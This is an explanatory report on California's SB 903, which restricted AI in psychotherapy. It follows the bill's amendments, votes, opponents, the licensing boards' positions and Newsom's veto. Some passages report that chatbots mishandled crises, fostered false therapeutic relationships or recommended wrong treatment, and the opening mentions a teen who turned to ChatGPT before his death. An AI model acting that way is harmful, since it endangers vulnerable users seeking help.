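Her testimony was a powerful argument for regulating chatbots, but SB 903 may not have helped her son. She said he turned to ChatGPT for companionship and advice, and ChatGPT is a general chatbot rather than a product sold as a therapist. The April text might have applied if a court had decided that ChatGPT was providing a service to treat or improve his mental health. The suicide-prevention rules in SB 243, which Newsom signed six months after Adam's death, address this danger more directly.

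Raine also argued that the bill changed less than its critics feared. She said that practicing therapy without a license was already illegal and that SB 903 "simply clarifies that AI is not exempt from that rule". If that is right, the rules for clinicians were the newer part of the bill.

### Why the senators voted yes

The second witness for the bill was Le Ondra Clark Harvey, a psychologist who runs the California Behavioral Health Association. She told the committee that the association's members serve more than two million Californians and include several companies that build AI products, and that the association had consulted those companies on the bill's language. Her main worry was that when people look for help because they are in crisis or isolated, a chatbot could mishandle the crisis or give them a false sense of a therapeutic relationship.

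Robert Boykin spoke against the bill for TechNet, a technology trade group. He twice agreed that nobody should advertise AI as replacing licensed professionals. He complained about journaling and check-in tools, triage, and the ban on training models with psychotherapy data. George Soares of the California Medical Association said he hoped amendments would let his group become neutral. A senator who listened to both had little reason to vote no, because neither defended the AI therapists that Padilla was attacking.

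The senators' comments show that they were relying on later amendments. Scott Wiener, a Democrat, said the bill still needed work but that he liked to let authors keep working on their bills at an early stage. Kelly Seyarto, a Republican filling in for an absent colleague, thought an AI should only direct people to real help from a human. He hoped Padilla could resolve the problems with administrative tools.

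Cabaldon voted yes too, but he disagreed with the supporters' confidence that they knew what AI could and couldn't do, because many of its apparent limits had changed in the short time since he became chair. He pointed out that California regulates barbers and cosmetologists much more strictly than AI, and has no agency that watches the technology and adjusts the rules, so legislators have to write the rules into statute and hope they last. He called the bill well calibrated, but said the opponents' concerns were "legit".

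The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee voted 8–0 for the bill. The vice chair, Republican Brian Jones, didn't vote. He told Padilla that he agreed there was a problem, had concerns about some of the details, and hoped to support the bill on the floor. Not voting was a friendlier gesture than it looks in the record, since the committee's *Senate Committee Roll Calls* show that he voted no on three other bills that day.

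### The supporters' case and its evidence

Supporters made two arguments. Padilla argued that therapy works because of empathy, lived experience, ethical judgment and trust, which AI cannot replicate. That is a claim about what machines can do, so Cabaldon's objection applies to it. The California Psychological Association and the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists added that an AI tool cannot bear legal or ethical responsibility for a patient in the way a clinician must. If a therapist breaches confidentiality or ignores a crisis, a board can take away her license. This second argument is much stronger because it remains true however good the models become.

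Accountability is a good reason to require that a licensed professional take responsibility for treatment. But the April text would also have stopped that professional from using AI to assess symptoms or detect emotions, even if she checked the results herself, and accountability is a weaker reason for that.

The research that staff cited was thin. Their main source on harm was an article on Stanford University's website about a 2025 Stanford study. It reported that AI therapy chatbots "may" be less effective than human therapists and "could" contribute to stigma and dangerous responses. Staff of the Senate Committee on Appropriations mistook the article's title for the study's. On April 20, Padilla told the committee that "an abundance of research" showed these tools doing more harm than good, but none of the studies cited in the Senate analyses supports a claim that strong.

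Padilla's list of dangers, including privacy, over-reliance and missed cues such as tone and eye contact, came from a 2025 paper by Hipgrave and colleagues on clinicians' views of AI chatbots. Clinicians know a lot about therapy, but the paper reports their opinions rather than measured effects on patients. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee quotes a passage from the paper that also lists benefits reported in other studies, such as reduced distress, cheaper care and round-the-clock availability, but Padilla's press releases mentioned only the risks.

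Some of the evidence favored chatbots. Staff of the Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development cited a 2014 experiment by Lucas and colleagues on interviews with a "virtual human". Participants who believed a computer controlled the virtual human were less afraid of disclosing personal information than those who believed a person did. The staff also cited a survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation and CNN in which one-third of people had trouble getting mental health services because of cost, shame and stigma. A cheap, anonymous chatbot might help with all three.

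Almost all of this concerned chatbots that people use on their own, while most of the bill regulated tools that clinicians use. Supporters offered much less evidence about those tools. In a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products*, Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser Permanente therapist and union member, said that AI was already "recommending the wrong type of treatment for our patients". Her claim was relevant, but she gave no cases or numbers. The same release cites a survey in which 80% of American Psychiatric Association members were at least moderately concerned that mental health professionals lacked adequate training in AI, but SB 903 did not require any training.

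### The cost estimate and the floor vote

The Senate Appropriations Committee voted 7–0 to put the bill on its suspense file on May 4 and 7–0 to release it on May 14. The committee's staff did not estimate the bill's cost in dollars or break it down by board, but they noted that boards might have one-time costs for writing regulations.

The boards' own cost estimates were modest, and some reached the Legislature only in the summer. The Board of Psychology expected more complaints, but both it and the Medical Board thought they could absorb the routine cost of handling them.

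The April amendments partly explain the low estimates. The boards already investigate complaints against therapists, whereas the January text would have given the Department of Consumer Affairs a new system of fines and hearings to run.

By mid-May, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed 36 organizations in support and six against. Many supporters were agencies that provide mental health care, but the list also included labor unions, the state PTA and Oakland Privacy. The six opponents were the two medical associations, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, ATA Action and Teladoc Health. The Board of Behavioral Sciences strongly supported clear limits on AI in psychotherapy but asked for "several clarifying amendments".

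The Senate passed the bill 39–0 on May 19 without making any changes. Jones voted for it, as he had hoped to. Roger Niello, a Republican who had supported it in committee on April 13, was the only senator who didn't vote. Padilla said after the vote that SB 903 "draws a clear line" between using AI as a professional's tool and using it in place of the professional. Senate staff had been unable to tell where that line was for triage.

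## What changed in the Assembly committees, and who objected?

Padilla rewrote SB 903 twice while it was in the Assembly's policy committees, undoing much of what the Senate had passed. The Senate's version reserved psychotherapy for licensed professionals and banned all use of AI in triage. By July 2, the rewrites had narrowed the first rule to a ban on advertising chatbots as therapists and allowed AI to carry out triage if a licensed professional approved the result. All of the bill's opponents remained opposed, and the telehealth company TimelyCare had joined them by mid-June.

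### The June 8 amendments

On June 8, Padilla replaced the rule reserving psychotherapy for licensed professionals with a ban on advertising or otherwise claiming to offer psychotherapy through companion chatbots. This removed the unintended threat to addiction counselors and kept the part of the rule that even TechNet's witness had accepted in April.

The new rule no longer covered companies that provide AI therapy without calling it that, but the bill's backers kept describing the older, stricter rule. In the July 1 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Padilla says the bill would prohibit companies from "offering or advertising" therapy unless a licensed professional is responsible for the care. He also promises patients "clear written disclosure", although spoken disclosure had been enough since April. In the same document, the psychologists' and family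 therapists' associations say the bill bans "providing" psychotherapy without a license. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Business and Professions made a similar mistake in June, writing that the bill would prohibit the use of companion chatbots to provide psychotherapy.

The change to the data rule fixed a plain drafting error. April's ban on storing psychotherapy data would have applied to a clinic keeping its patients' records or a note-taking company briefly holding a transcript. Padilla limited the ban to conduct that was already unlawful. He also required AI use in patient records to comply with all of California's medical privacy law, where the April text had cited only the section on releasing outpatient psychotherapy records. And he dropped a requirement that AI use only anonymized data to track a client's progress, which is hard to do without knowing whose data it is.

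The marked-up bill text shows that the duty to tell patients the purpose of the AI tool that will record them had been in the bill since January. It looks like a new addition in the June version because the digest at the top mentions it there for the first time.

Other June amendments narrowed the bill's definitions. Padilla removed emotional support and feedback meant to promote "psychological growth" from the definition of psychotherapeutic communication, and excluded general wellness education. These changes addressed much of TechNet's complaint about journaling and check-in tools. He also cut the word "improve" from the definition of psychotherapy services. That word could have covered a meditation app, which may well improve someone's mental health but doesn't usually aim to treat a disorder.

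Padilla also exempted academic and nonprofit research, as the California Medical Association's witness had asked in April. He replaced the bill's cross-reference to the Evidence Code with a list of licensed professionals. The code includes psychiatrists authorized to practice "in any state or nation", but the new list required authorization in California.

He handled FDA-cleared products less carefully. The June text let AI hold therapeutic conversations with patients only if the FDA had approved it for that use and it complied with HIPAA. But the same text contained the blanket exemption for FDA-cleared tools, so an approved chatbot would never have had to meet the bill's HIPAA condition.

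### The June 16 hearing

The June 8 amendments did not touch the bans on AI triage and on detecting emotions.

The bans were the only policy problem that staff of the Assembly Committee on Business and Professions raised before the June 16 hearing. They reported complaints from "multiple stakeholders." The staff agreed that AI should not diagnose anyone or interfere with a professional's judgment, but they worried about patients in crisis. They wanted the bill to permit "valuable triage functions" that did not replace a human's assessment, and they asked Padilla to keep working on the language.

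The committee passed the bill 17–0 without amending it. Three of the votes came from the bill's Assembly coauthors, Addis, Lowenthal and Pellerin, and four came from Republicans. Jasmeet Bains, a Democrat, and Phillip Chen, a Republican, did not vote, but both voted for the bill on the floor in August. As in the Senate, members passed the bill with a known problem and left the author to fix it, which this time he did within about two weeks.

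### The July 1 hearing and the July 2 amendments

Padilla agreed to new amendments before the July 1 hearing of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which passed the bill with them included. They appeared in the bill's text the next day. Committee staff called them "clarifying amendments", which understates the changes.

The most important amendment applied the words "without review and approval by a licensed professional" to all five restricted acts. In the June text, those words had applied only to recommendations, assessment results, diagnoses and treatment plans. The change allowed AI triage and emotion detection, which had been prohibited, if a professional reviewed and approved them. It also allowed therapeutic conversations with patients on the same condition, where previously they had needed the FDA's permission. Padilla could also drop "independent" from the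 ban on AI making "independent therapeutic decisions", because a decision that a professional has to approve isn't independent.

This mostly solved the problem the Business and Professions staff had raised, though a patient in crisis might still have to wait for a professional's approval.

Another amendment closed a loophole that the June changes had made worse. The bill defined "use of artificial intelligence" as using it for administrative or supplementary support, and then restricted only that use. This hardly mattered as long as the bill also reserved psychotherapy for licensed professionals. After the June 8 changes dropped that rule, a chatbot company faced only the restrictions on specific acts, and the one on talking to patients applied only in a clinical or professional setting. A company whose chatbot treated people at home could have argued that the bill didn't apply to it.

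Padilla deleted the definition and added the direct rule limiting AI to support tasks. This closed the loophole, but it also made the bill depend much more on its broad definition of psychotherapy services.

The July digest also says that the bill restricts what an "individual, corporation, or entity" may let AI do, where the June digest had said "a licensed professional". The bill itself had used the broader phrase since April 7. A less noticeable change in wording did extend the bill. Its restrictions had applied to people and companies "providing" psychotherapy or conducting triage, but now applied whenever someone used AI "in connection with" either activity. That could include a company that only runs the intake software.

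Padilla also deleted the blanket exemption for FDA-cleared tools. He widened the chatbot exception, which had covered tools the FDA had "approved", to cover those it had "approved or cleared". The deleted exemption had also covered tools the FDA had "authorized", a word the agency uses for some new kinds of device. The July text doesn't mention authorized tools, perhaps by oversight.

The July text also changed who was responsible for AI tools. In June, a therapist who chose her own tool was responsible for deploying it lawfully, and an employer was responsible for any tool that it "required or authorized". If a clinic allowed a tool that its therapist had chosen, both rules applied and made different parties responsible for the same thing. The new text made the therapist responsible for her own use and that of anyone she supervised, whoever had chosen the tool, while the employer remained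 responsible for deployment. This was clearer, but it exposed therapists to discipline over software they could not refuse, and the Assembly had to add a protection for them in August.

Padilla made two smaller amendments. The June text had banned advertising "companion chatbots" as therapy without defining the term, so he added the definition from SB 243. He also added psychiatric nurse practitioners to the list of licensed professionals.

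The committee passed the amended bill 14–1. Carl DeMaio, a San Diego Republican, cast the no vote, and in August he cast the only vote against the bill on the Assembly floor. His reason does not appear in the published analyses or vote records. The committee's other Republicans, Josh Hoover, Alexandra Macedo and Joe Patterson, all voted yes, so party doesn't explain his opposition.

### The opponents' case

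TimelyCare joined the six groups that had opposed the bill in the Senate, bringing the number of opponents to seven. None was a health insurer. The doctors' association opposed the bill, while the associations of psychologists, family therapists, school counselors and school psychologists supported it.

The July 1 analysis lists all seven opponents as "oppose unless amended", which means they were open to negotiating with the bill's author. They mostly wanted clinicians and health companies to be freer to use AI, and no opponent defended selling a chatbot as a therapist in the letters that the Assembly committees quote.

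The medical and hospital associations, which thought the law already banned AI psychotherapy, warned that section 4989.84 could have "unintended consequences with existing licensure laws". They don't specify those consequences in the quoted parts of their letters. One plausible worry is that if the Legislature passes a special rule against AI psychotherapy, a court might infer that the general licensing laws don't cover AI in other fields.

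The sponsors replied that the bill would tie psychotherapy to people whom the licensing boards can regulate. That doesn't really answer the objection, since existing law does the same. The American Psychological Association had given a better answer in its 2024 letter to the Federal Trade Commission, suggesting that chatbots may escape licensing laws because they are not human. The June amendments reduced the overlap with the laws against unlicensed practice. But a ban on calling a chatbot a therapist overlaps with AB 489, the 2025 law on professional titles, so some of the duplication shifted to that law.

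The same two associations told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the June text would restrict screening and scheduling tools that "direct patients to the right care at the right time". They were right about screening, but every version of the bill allowed ordinary scheduling.

The psychologists' and family therapists' associations answered that the bill "does not prohibit the use of AI" and only ensures that there is "a human in the loop". This wasn't true of the text they were defending, which banned the use of AI for triage and emotion detection even with a human in the loop. It became roughly true the next day, when the approval rule replaced those bans.

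The approval rule still left opponents with a reasonable complaint. Screening software is most useful before a patient has seen a professional, and it saves less time if a professional must approve each result. Telehealth companies had the most to lose, since Teladoc had told the Senate that such software was already matching patients to care. All seven groups were still listed as opponents in August.

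TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce wrote jointly that the bill limited clinicians' use of AI "even where the clinician retains full responsibility for care", and that it prohibited or severely limited many beneficial uses already widely accepted. In its May summary of the opposition, the Medical Board of California also reported opponents' argument that the law should reinforce the clinician's role as the final decision-maker rather than constrain it.

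Padilla usually replied that AI lacks a therapist's judgment and bears no responsibility for patients. That argument is weak in the situation TechNet described, where the therapist is still present and accepts responsibility.

The July 2 amendments incorporated most of TechNet's point but created an apparent conflict between two sections. Section 4989.84 now let AI do clinical work with a professional's approval, while a new sentence in section 4989.83 allowed providers to use AI "only" for support. A psychologist who reviewed and adopted an AI-drafted treatment plan would have complied with section 4989.84 but arguably violated section 4989.83. The Assembly reconciled the two sections in August.

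According to the Medical Board of California, opponents also said that the bill failed to distinguish between administrative tools, software that supports clinical decisions, and systems that act on their own. They feared that clinicians who couldn't tell which tools were legal would avoid useful ones. The June definitions partly addressed this concern by excluding wellness education and emotional support outside treatment. The July text then used the word "facilitates" without defining it, which created new uncertainty about which companies the bill covered. None of the quoted replies from Padilla or the sponsors directly addresses the opponents' objection.

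The medical and hospital associations said AI could improve the quality and affordability of health care. Padilla replied that AI was "not fit to take over the jobs of human therapists", even with a shortage of treatment.

The July 1 analysis contains some evidence for a middle position, in which AI supplements a therapist. Staff cited Chang and colleagues (2024), who studied health care workers using Wysa during the COVID-19 pandemic. Users were three times as likely to complete therapy sessions when they also used the app's AI tools between sessions. This was an evaluation of an existing service, so more motivated users may have been more likely both to use the tools and to complete sessions. Staff wrote that therapy chatbots improve symptoms about half as much as conventional cognitive behavioral therapy, but their source was a blog post on a software development website. They also cited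 a survey in which half of psychiatrists and over 70% of counselors worried that AI would make mental health worse overall.

The amendments didn't settle the access question, and the approval rule complicates it by taking up professionals' time, which California is short of. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how often the software makes mistakes that a professional would catch, and neither side offered figures on that.

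### The licensing boards

The California Board of Behavioral Sciences voted on May 8 to support the bill if it was amended. The board had supported AB 489 in 2025, and it was starting to receive complaints about AI in therapy. One was about a therapist who had accidentally pasted a client's identifying information into an AI tool. Another was about a therapist who used AI to guide what she said during a session. The July text would probably have allowed this use of AI, because a therapist who reads a suggestion and decides to use it has arguably reviewed and approved it.

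The board would have had to enforce the bill, and most of its requests were meant to make that possible. It needed to know whom the bill covered, what they could do, and which board would handle a case. Staff later checked each request against the July 2 text.

| What the Board of Behavioral Sciences asked for | Position in the July 2 text |
|---|---|
| Count licensed educational psychologists and social work interns as licensed professionals | Done on June 8 |
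| Require a professional to review AI analysis of client data, and consider requiring review of the other support tasks | Done for data analysis only |
| State directly which uses of AI are allowed | Done on July 2 |
| Say whether consent is needed for all uses of AI or only for recording | Clear enough, in staff's view: only for recording and transcribing |
| Say which board is responsible when a violator claims no particular license | Not done |
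| Require written consent | Not done |
| Consider using the board's own definition of religious counseling | Not done |
| Consider allowing skill-building apps alongside treatment by a professional | Not done, unless the apps count as self-help materials |

The board described the last two as optional. In a separate bill, AB 1598, it was pursuing a stricter definition of religious counseling than the one in SB 903. That definition covered only clergy who work under an established religious body and charge no separate fee, and it excluded the diagnosis or treatment of mental disorders. Under SB 903, a pastor who charged for private sessions could have qualified for the exemption and used AI in them however he liked, as long as the sessions were explicitly faith-based and he didn't present them as clinical care.

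Staff still listed the board's position as "support if amended" when they reviewed the July text.

No licensing board opposed the bill. The Board of Psychology, the Board of Registered Nursing and the Osteopathic Medical Board supported it. The Medical Board of California, which licenses most of the state's doctors, was neutral. In May, its staff had recommended taking no position, but called several provisions "laudable", including the consent requirement and the limits on AI making decisions by itself. They suggested that the board could ask for an amendment removing physicians from the bill if members thought it unsuitable for medicine.

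The Medical Board's staff had found the ban on detecting emotions unclear and perhaps unnecessary, given the bill's other restrictions. They also thought the list of things that don't count as consent would be hard to enforce. The July text allowed emotion detection with approval but still didn't define it, so it was unclear whether an app that notes that a patient sounds tired would be detecting a mental state.

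Removing the word "improve" did not address critics' other main objection, that "psychotherapy services" included prescribing medication. A psychiatrist who prescribes an antidepressant is treating a disorder, so the amended bill still applied to software that helps psychiatrists choose drugs, even if the software had nothing to do with talking to patients.

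## What happened in August 2026?

At the start of August, SB 903 still needed approval from the Assembly Appropriations Committee and the full Assembly, then a second Senate vote, before the session ended on August 31. It got all three with one vote against it. The Assembly amended the bill for the last time, mainly to protect therapists whose employers make them use faulty software and to let AI give patients simple screening questionnaires. All seven groups that opposed the bill still opposed it after the changes.

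### Eight days on the suspense file

On August 5, the Assembly Appropriations Committee put SB 903 on its suspense file, the holding list for bills with notable costs. The committee's staff gave no total cost. They reported that the Board of Behavioral Sciences expected more complaints and enforcement work but couldn't estimate the expense. The other boards expected only minor costs unless the Medical Board had to seek an injunction.

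The staff expected the money to come from the Behavioral Sciences Fund and the Contingent Fund of the Medical Board, which depend mostly on license fees. Therapists and doctors would therefore have paid for much of the enforcement, including any cases against chatbot companies, which pay no license fees.

The California Board of Behavioral Sciences estimated that it would receive 150 more complaints a year about its own licensees, a 5% rise. The half-time analyst it wanted to handle them would probably have cost less than the Assembly's $150,000 threshold for the suspense file. The bill therefore more likely went to the suspense file because of the costs the board couldn't estimate, for cases against employers and unlicensed companies.

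The bill might also have cost counties money. According to the Legislative Counsel's digest, it would have expanded existing crimes, because violations of the therapist licensing acts and some breaches of medical privacy are already criminal. Counties would have had to pay for any extra prosecutions without state reimbursement, since the California Constitution doesn't require the state to cover costs that arise from creating or redefining a crime.

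The appropriations staff also described the bill as stricter than it was. Since July 2, the bill had allowed any of the five restricted acts if a professional approved it, but the staff's summary mentioned approval only for recommendations, assessment results, diagnoses and treatment plans. Anyone who relied on the summary would have thought SB 903 still banned AI triage outright.

On August 13, the committee voted 13–0 to release the bill without amending it. All 11 Democrats and two Republicans, Diane Dixon and Josh Hoover, voted for it. The other two Republicans, Tri Ta and David Tangipa, didn't vote. The Assembly then suspended its Rule 63 and gave the bill its second reading the same day, which left only the floor debate and vote.

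### News coverage of an old bill

On August 6, Jacqueline So (2026) reported in the magazine *Canadian Lawyer* that California "has proposed a bill" to keep chatbots out of mental health therapy. The article, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*, credited the Associated Press with the story.

Padilla had introduced the bill more than six months earlier, the Senate had passed it in May, and two Assembly committees had approved it since. The Legislature had less than four weeks left to act on it, though a reader of the article could easily have thought that the debate was just beginning.

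The headline was also too broad, since the July text let AI take part in treatment under a professional's supervision. The article itself was more accurate, saying that AI tools could make therapy-related decisions only if a licensed professional assessed them, and that companies could not market chatbots as therapists. Its description of the approval rule was closer to the bill's text than the appropriations staff's summary from the day before.

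The coverage probably changed few votes. Only one legislator had voted against SB 903 by then, and only one did afterward.

### The 55–17 vote on August 21

The Assembly amended the bill on the floor on August 21, after voting 55–17 to suspend its Rule 69(b)(1). Rule 69 governs floor amendments, so members were voting on whether to allow a late change to the bill that day, not on whether AI should do psychotherapy.

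The roll call nine days later confirms that most of the 17 had no strong objection to SB 903. Only five Assembly members failed to vote for the bill (one voted no and four didn't vote), so at least 12 of the 17 voted for it.

LegiScan gives the totals for the vote on suspending the rule but no names, and it leaves the vote out of its list of roll calls on the bill, so any explanation of the 17 noes is a guess. A plausible one is that members voted mostly along party lines, since Republicans held about a quarter of the Assembly's seats. A minority party has good reason to oppose waiving the rules for late amendments, even when it likes the bill, because the majority can use the same shortcut on bills the minority opposes.

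### What the August 21 amendments changed

The amendments made five substantive changes to the July 2 text. None of the published committee or floor analyses identifies who asked for them, but some of the changes match earlier complaints.

| Section | July 2 text | August 21 text | Earlier complaint on the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4989.82(e), licensed professionals | Educational psychologists not among the approved supervisors of associate professional clinical counselors | Added to the approved supervisors | None in the published analyses |
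| 4989.83(a), support tasks | Providers may use AI only for administrative or supplementary support | Same, "except as otherwise provided in Section 4989.84" | None in the published analyses |
| 4989.84(c), therapists' responsibility | Therapists responsible for their own use of AI and that of people they supervise | Same, but no discipline under the act for faults that come solely from a tool the employer required | None in the published analyses |
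| 4989.84(e), uses that need no approval | No such subsection | Advice to see a professional, standardized questionnaires, appointments | Teladoc Health, the medical and hospital associations, and Assembly staff, on screening |
| 4989.86(e), unclear jurisdiction | No rule | The director of the Department of Consumer Affairs chooses the board | Board of Behavioral Sciences |

The change to the list of supervisors corrected a small omission from July, when Padilla added educational psychologists to the list for associate family therapists but not to the one for associate counselors. Associate counselors are still working toward a full license, and the bill counted them as licensed professionals only if someone on the approved list supervised them.

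The Assembly kept the July sentence on tools that the FDA has "approved or cleared", but the new exception in section 4989.83 probably helped those tools. Under the July text, a clinic that gave its patients an FDA-cleared therapy chatbot could have complied with section 4989.84 but violated section 4989.83, because talking to patients about their treatment isn't a support task. The August text removed that conflict and the similar one over treatment plans drafted by AI and approved by a psychologist.

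#### Therapists and their employers

The protection for therapists served the interests of the bill's sponsors, especially the National Union of Healthcare Workers. The union's members include therapists at Kaiser Permanente, and therapists at large health systems usually don't choose the software they use. The union may well have asked for the change, but no published document confirms this.

With the therapist protected, the employer became the main target when a tool it required broke the rules. No board clearly had jurisdiction over employers, and that problem became more serious because the bill could have excused the therapist and left nobody able to act against the clinic.

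The rule on unclear jurisdiction partly solved this problem by letting the director assign such cases to a board. The Assembly added the rule about a week after the Board of Behavioral Sciences met on August 13 and 14. That board had been asking for something like it since May, so the timing is only weak evidence that the meeting prompted the amendment.

#### Screening and suicidal users

The new list of permitted uses was the Assembly's main concession on screening, and it partly addressed an objection Teladoc Health had made in the spring. In a letter quoted by the Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development, Teladoc argued that SB 903 contradicted Padilla's own SB 243. That 2025 law requires companion chatbots to respond to suicidal users, which Teladoc thought meant detecting their mental states. At the time, SB 903 banned AI from detecting mental states in psychotherapy.

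Teladoc overstated the conflict. SB 243 requires a response when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and a program can recognize a plain statement of them without analyzing the user's mood. Still, a cautious company might have worried that recognizing such a statement counted as detection. The July approval rule did little to ease that worry because it was impractical in a live conversation.

The August text let AI recommend seeing a licensed professional in response to a person's "articulated expression of serious mental health concerns". The word "articulated" seems meant to avoid the detection problem. The software could respond this way to a patient who typed that he couldn't go on. It would still need a professional's approval if the patient said he was fine and it inferred despair from his flat voice.

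The August list does not include two other kinds of tools that opponents wanted to protect. Teladoc had defended journals that use AI to guide patients through check-ins, and ATA Action had defended software that tracks patients' emotions between sessions. A journal that only recorded entries might have counted as supplementary support, but one that assessed the patient's mood would have needed approval.

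The permission for scheduling and reminders added little, because the bill already treated these as administrative support. But the bill defined administrative support as help for a licensed professional, so a family practice without a therapist or psychiatrist might have doubted whether its booking software qualified. The new permission did not have this condition, so it could have removed that doubt.

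The Assembly did not change the broad definition of psychotherapy services, the undefined word "facilitates" or the approval rule for AI triage. These were the largest remaining problems for technology and telehealth companies, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses still listed all seven opponents on October 1. By late August, the office listed 52 organizations in support, up from 36 in May. The new supporters included the service workers' union SEIU California and the Steinberg Institute, a mental health policy group.

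### The final votes

The Assembly took up the amended bill on Sunday, August 30. Gail Pellerin, a Democratic coauthor, presented it for Padilla. The Assembly Committee on Business and Professions overstated the bill's advertising ban at the start of its floor analysis, writing that the bill "prohibits the use of companion chatbots in the provision of psychotherapy services". Newsom later described the bill in almost the same words in his veto message.

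The bill passed 74–1. Carl DeMaio, who had also voted against it in committee, cast the only no vote. Ta and Tangipa again didn't vote, and neither did Natasha Johnson or Tom Lackey. These five members were all Republicans, but 14 other Republicans voted for the bill, including Dixon and Hoover.

The Assembly vote was 74–1, according to the official roll call, which names 74 members voting yes and only DeMaio voting no. The press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office gave the vote as 71–4. The difference is unexplained, but both counts total 75 votes. Assembly members can change their votes after a roll call if the result stays the same, so the office may have copied an early count before three members switched from no to yes, or it may have made a mistake. Someone may have counted the four members who didn't vote as noes, but that wouldn't explain why the press release has three fewer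 yes votes.

The Senate approved the Assembly's amendments 40–0 the next day, the last day of the session. Roger Niello, the only senator who hadn't voted in May, voted yes this time.

Senators had a misleading summary of the bill they were accepting. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses had finished its report the evening before, but the summary at the top still described a ban on offering psychotherapy unless a licensed professional conducted it, a rule Padilla had removed on June 8. The summary also made the new protection for therapists sound like general immunity for "actions undertaken by AI", when it covered only faults in tools that an employer required. The detailed list further down was mostly right about the advertising ban and the new permissions. A senator who read the whole report could have worked out what the bill did, but few had much reason to read it all because there was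 no organized opposition in the Senate.

Padilla announced in a press release that the Legislature had moved to "ban dangerous AI therapy bots". As evidence of demand for them, the release cited a *Harvard Business Review* report that therapy and companionship were among the most popular uses of ChatGPT. ChatGPT was an awkward example because it is a general chatbot, and the advertising ban wouldn't apply to it unless its maker presented it as offering therapy.

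In the same release, Ben Eichert of the National Union of Healthcare Workers described the bill more modestly, as requiring "meaningful human oversight". That description fits most of the final text better. Le Ondra Clark Harvey of the California Behavioral Health Association said the bill balanced consumer protection with access to useful tools, and urged Newsom to sign it.

The enrolled bill is dated September 4. The Legislature delivered it to the governor at 2 p.m. on September 9, which gave him three weeks to decide.

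## Why did the governor veto it?

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 903 because he thought its restrictions on AI and its definition of psychotherapy services were too broad. According to Azra Bihorac, a physician who publishes the website Nonalgorithmic, the restrictions criticized in his veto message included the rule that a professional must directly approve routine screening determinations. Newsom invited further work on preserving professional judgment without the bill's full set of requirements.

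According to Bihorac, Newsom didn't object to the ban on advertising chatbots as therapists, the consent rule for recordings, or the protection for therapists whose employers require faulty software. But he couldn't keep those parts and reject the rest, because a California governor can strike individual items only from spending bills. It was also too late to ask for amendments, since the Legislature had adjourned on August 31.

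Newsom could have signed the bill with a message asking for a follow-up bill to narrow it. He attached signing messages to at least two workplace surveillance bills the day he vetoed SB 903 (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). But this was his last year in office, so another governor would have had to approve the corrections.

### Was the bill too broad?

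The best example for Newsom's side is family doctors, who often treat depression, usually with medication. Under the bill's definition, a family doctor who prescribed an antidepressant would have been providing psychotherapy services. If she used AI to draft a diagnosis or treatment plan, someone on the bill's list of licensed professionals would have had to approve it, and most family doctors weren't on the list. Most could therefore have diagnosed and treated a patient themselves but not approved an AI draft of the same decision. This was probably an accident, since it's hard to see why anyone would want such a rule.

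The objection is weaker for psychiatrists and psychologists, who could have approved AI's work themselves. A psychiatrist who uses software to help choose a drug already reads the suggestion before she writes the prescription, so she would have had to change almost nothing to comply with the bill.

The bill probably didn't cover general chatbots, but their makers couldn't have been sure. A cautious company might have stopped its chatbot from discussing depression with anyone in California, which would have been a real loss to people who can't find a therapist. But a company that wrongly assumed the bill didn't cover its chatbot would mainly have risked a court order to stop.

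Supporters could also defend the rule's breadth, since Padilla broadened it in July to close a loophole for chatbots that treat people at home. That's a good reason to cover unlicensed companies, but it doesn't explain how the bill treated family doctors. The bill could have avoided most of that problem by letting any physician approve AI's work within her own practice and by defining psychotherapy as treatment that works mainly through communication. Medical Board of California staff had suggested such a definition in the spring, so Padilla had notice of the problem months before the veto.

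The way people described the bill probably didn't help its chances. *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026) reported Senator Steve Padilla's view that AI could do administrative work and support clinicians but could not practice psychotherapy. The enrolled bill was less strict than that. Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor's desk* repeated a claim from Padilla's office that the bill would prohibit AI from "providing or advertising" therapy. *What AI mental health support looks like as California sets new limits* (Vargas, 2026), a report by the television station KYMA, described the bill similarly.

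In his message, Newsom also described the bill as prohibiting companion chatbots in psychotherapy services. The section on companion chatbots banned only marketing them as therapy. His description is roughly right only on the broadest reading of a separate provision, which limited AI to support tasks. He may have chosen that reading deliberately, or his staff may have relied on one of the inaccurate summaries.

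### Was the screening objection fair?

The August amendments already allowed AI to give and score standard questionnaires, the most routine part of screening, without approval. Newsom was wrong if he meant that someone would have to approve every questionnaire score.

The bill might also not have covered some simple decisions. Suppose a clinic's rule is that anyone who scores ten or more gets a call from a therapist within a week. An ordinary program can apply that rule by checking whether the score is at least ten. In the California Legislature's *Mental health professionals*, Senate staff cite the state's general definition of AI, which covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. A program that only compares two numbers doesn't obviously do that, so the clinic could argue that it wasn't using AI.

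But the objection does apply to software that makes more complicated judgments. The bill would have required a professional to approve the result if AI weighed a patient's answers, history and messages to decide how soon the patient should be seen, or whether the patient needed weekly therapy or a hospital program. Large telehealth companies make these decisions routinely.

The bill did not make clear whether a psychologist could approve a tool once and then let it run, which would have kept the burden small. Bihorac's summary of the veto message refers to "direct approval", which suggests Newsom thought a professional would have to approve each result.

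The argument for Newsom's position is strong. Approving a computer's rankings takes time that therapists could spend with patients, and waiting for approval could delay urgent care. The bill was also odd because it restricted only AI. It would not have stopped a receptionist with no clinical training from sorting the waiting list by guesswork, but it would have required a professional to approve the rankings of software that did the job better.

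The argument for the bill is that mistakes are hardest to see in screening. A therapist can notice when AI drafts a bad treatment plan, but if AI wrongly puts a patient at the bottom of the waiting list, the professional who might have caught the mistake never meets him. Scores can also mislead, because many depression questionnaires include a question about suicidal thoughts, and someone can answer yes to it and still have a fairly low total. A psychologist who looks at the answers would quickly spot that.

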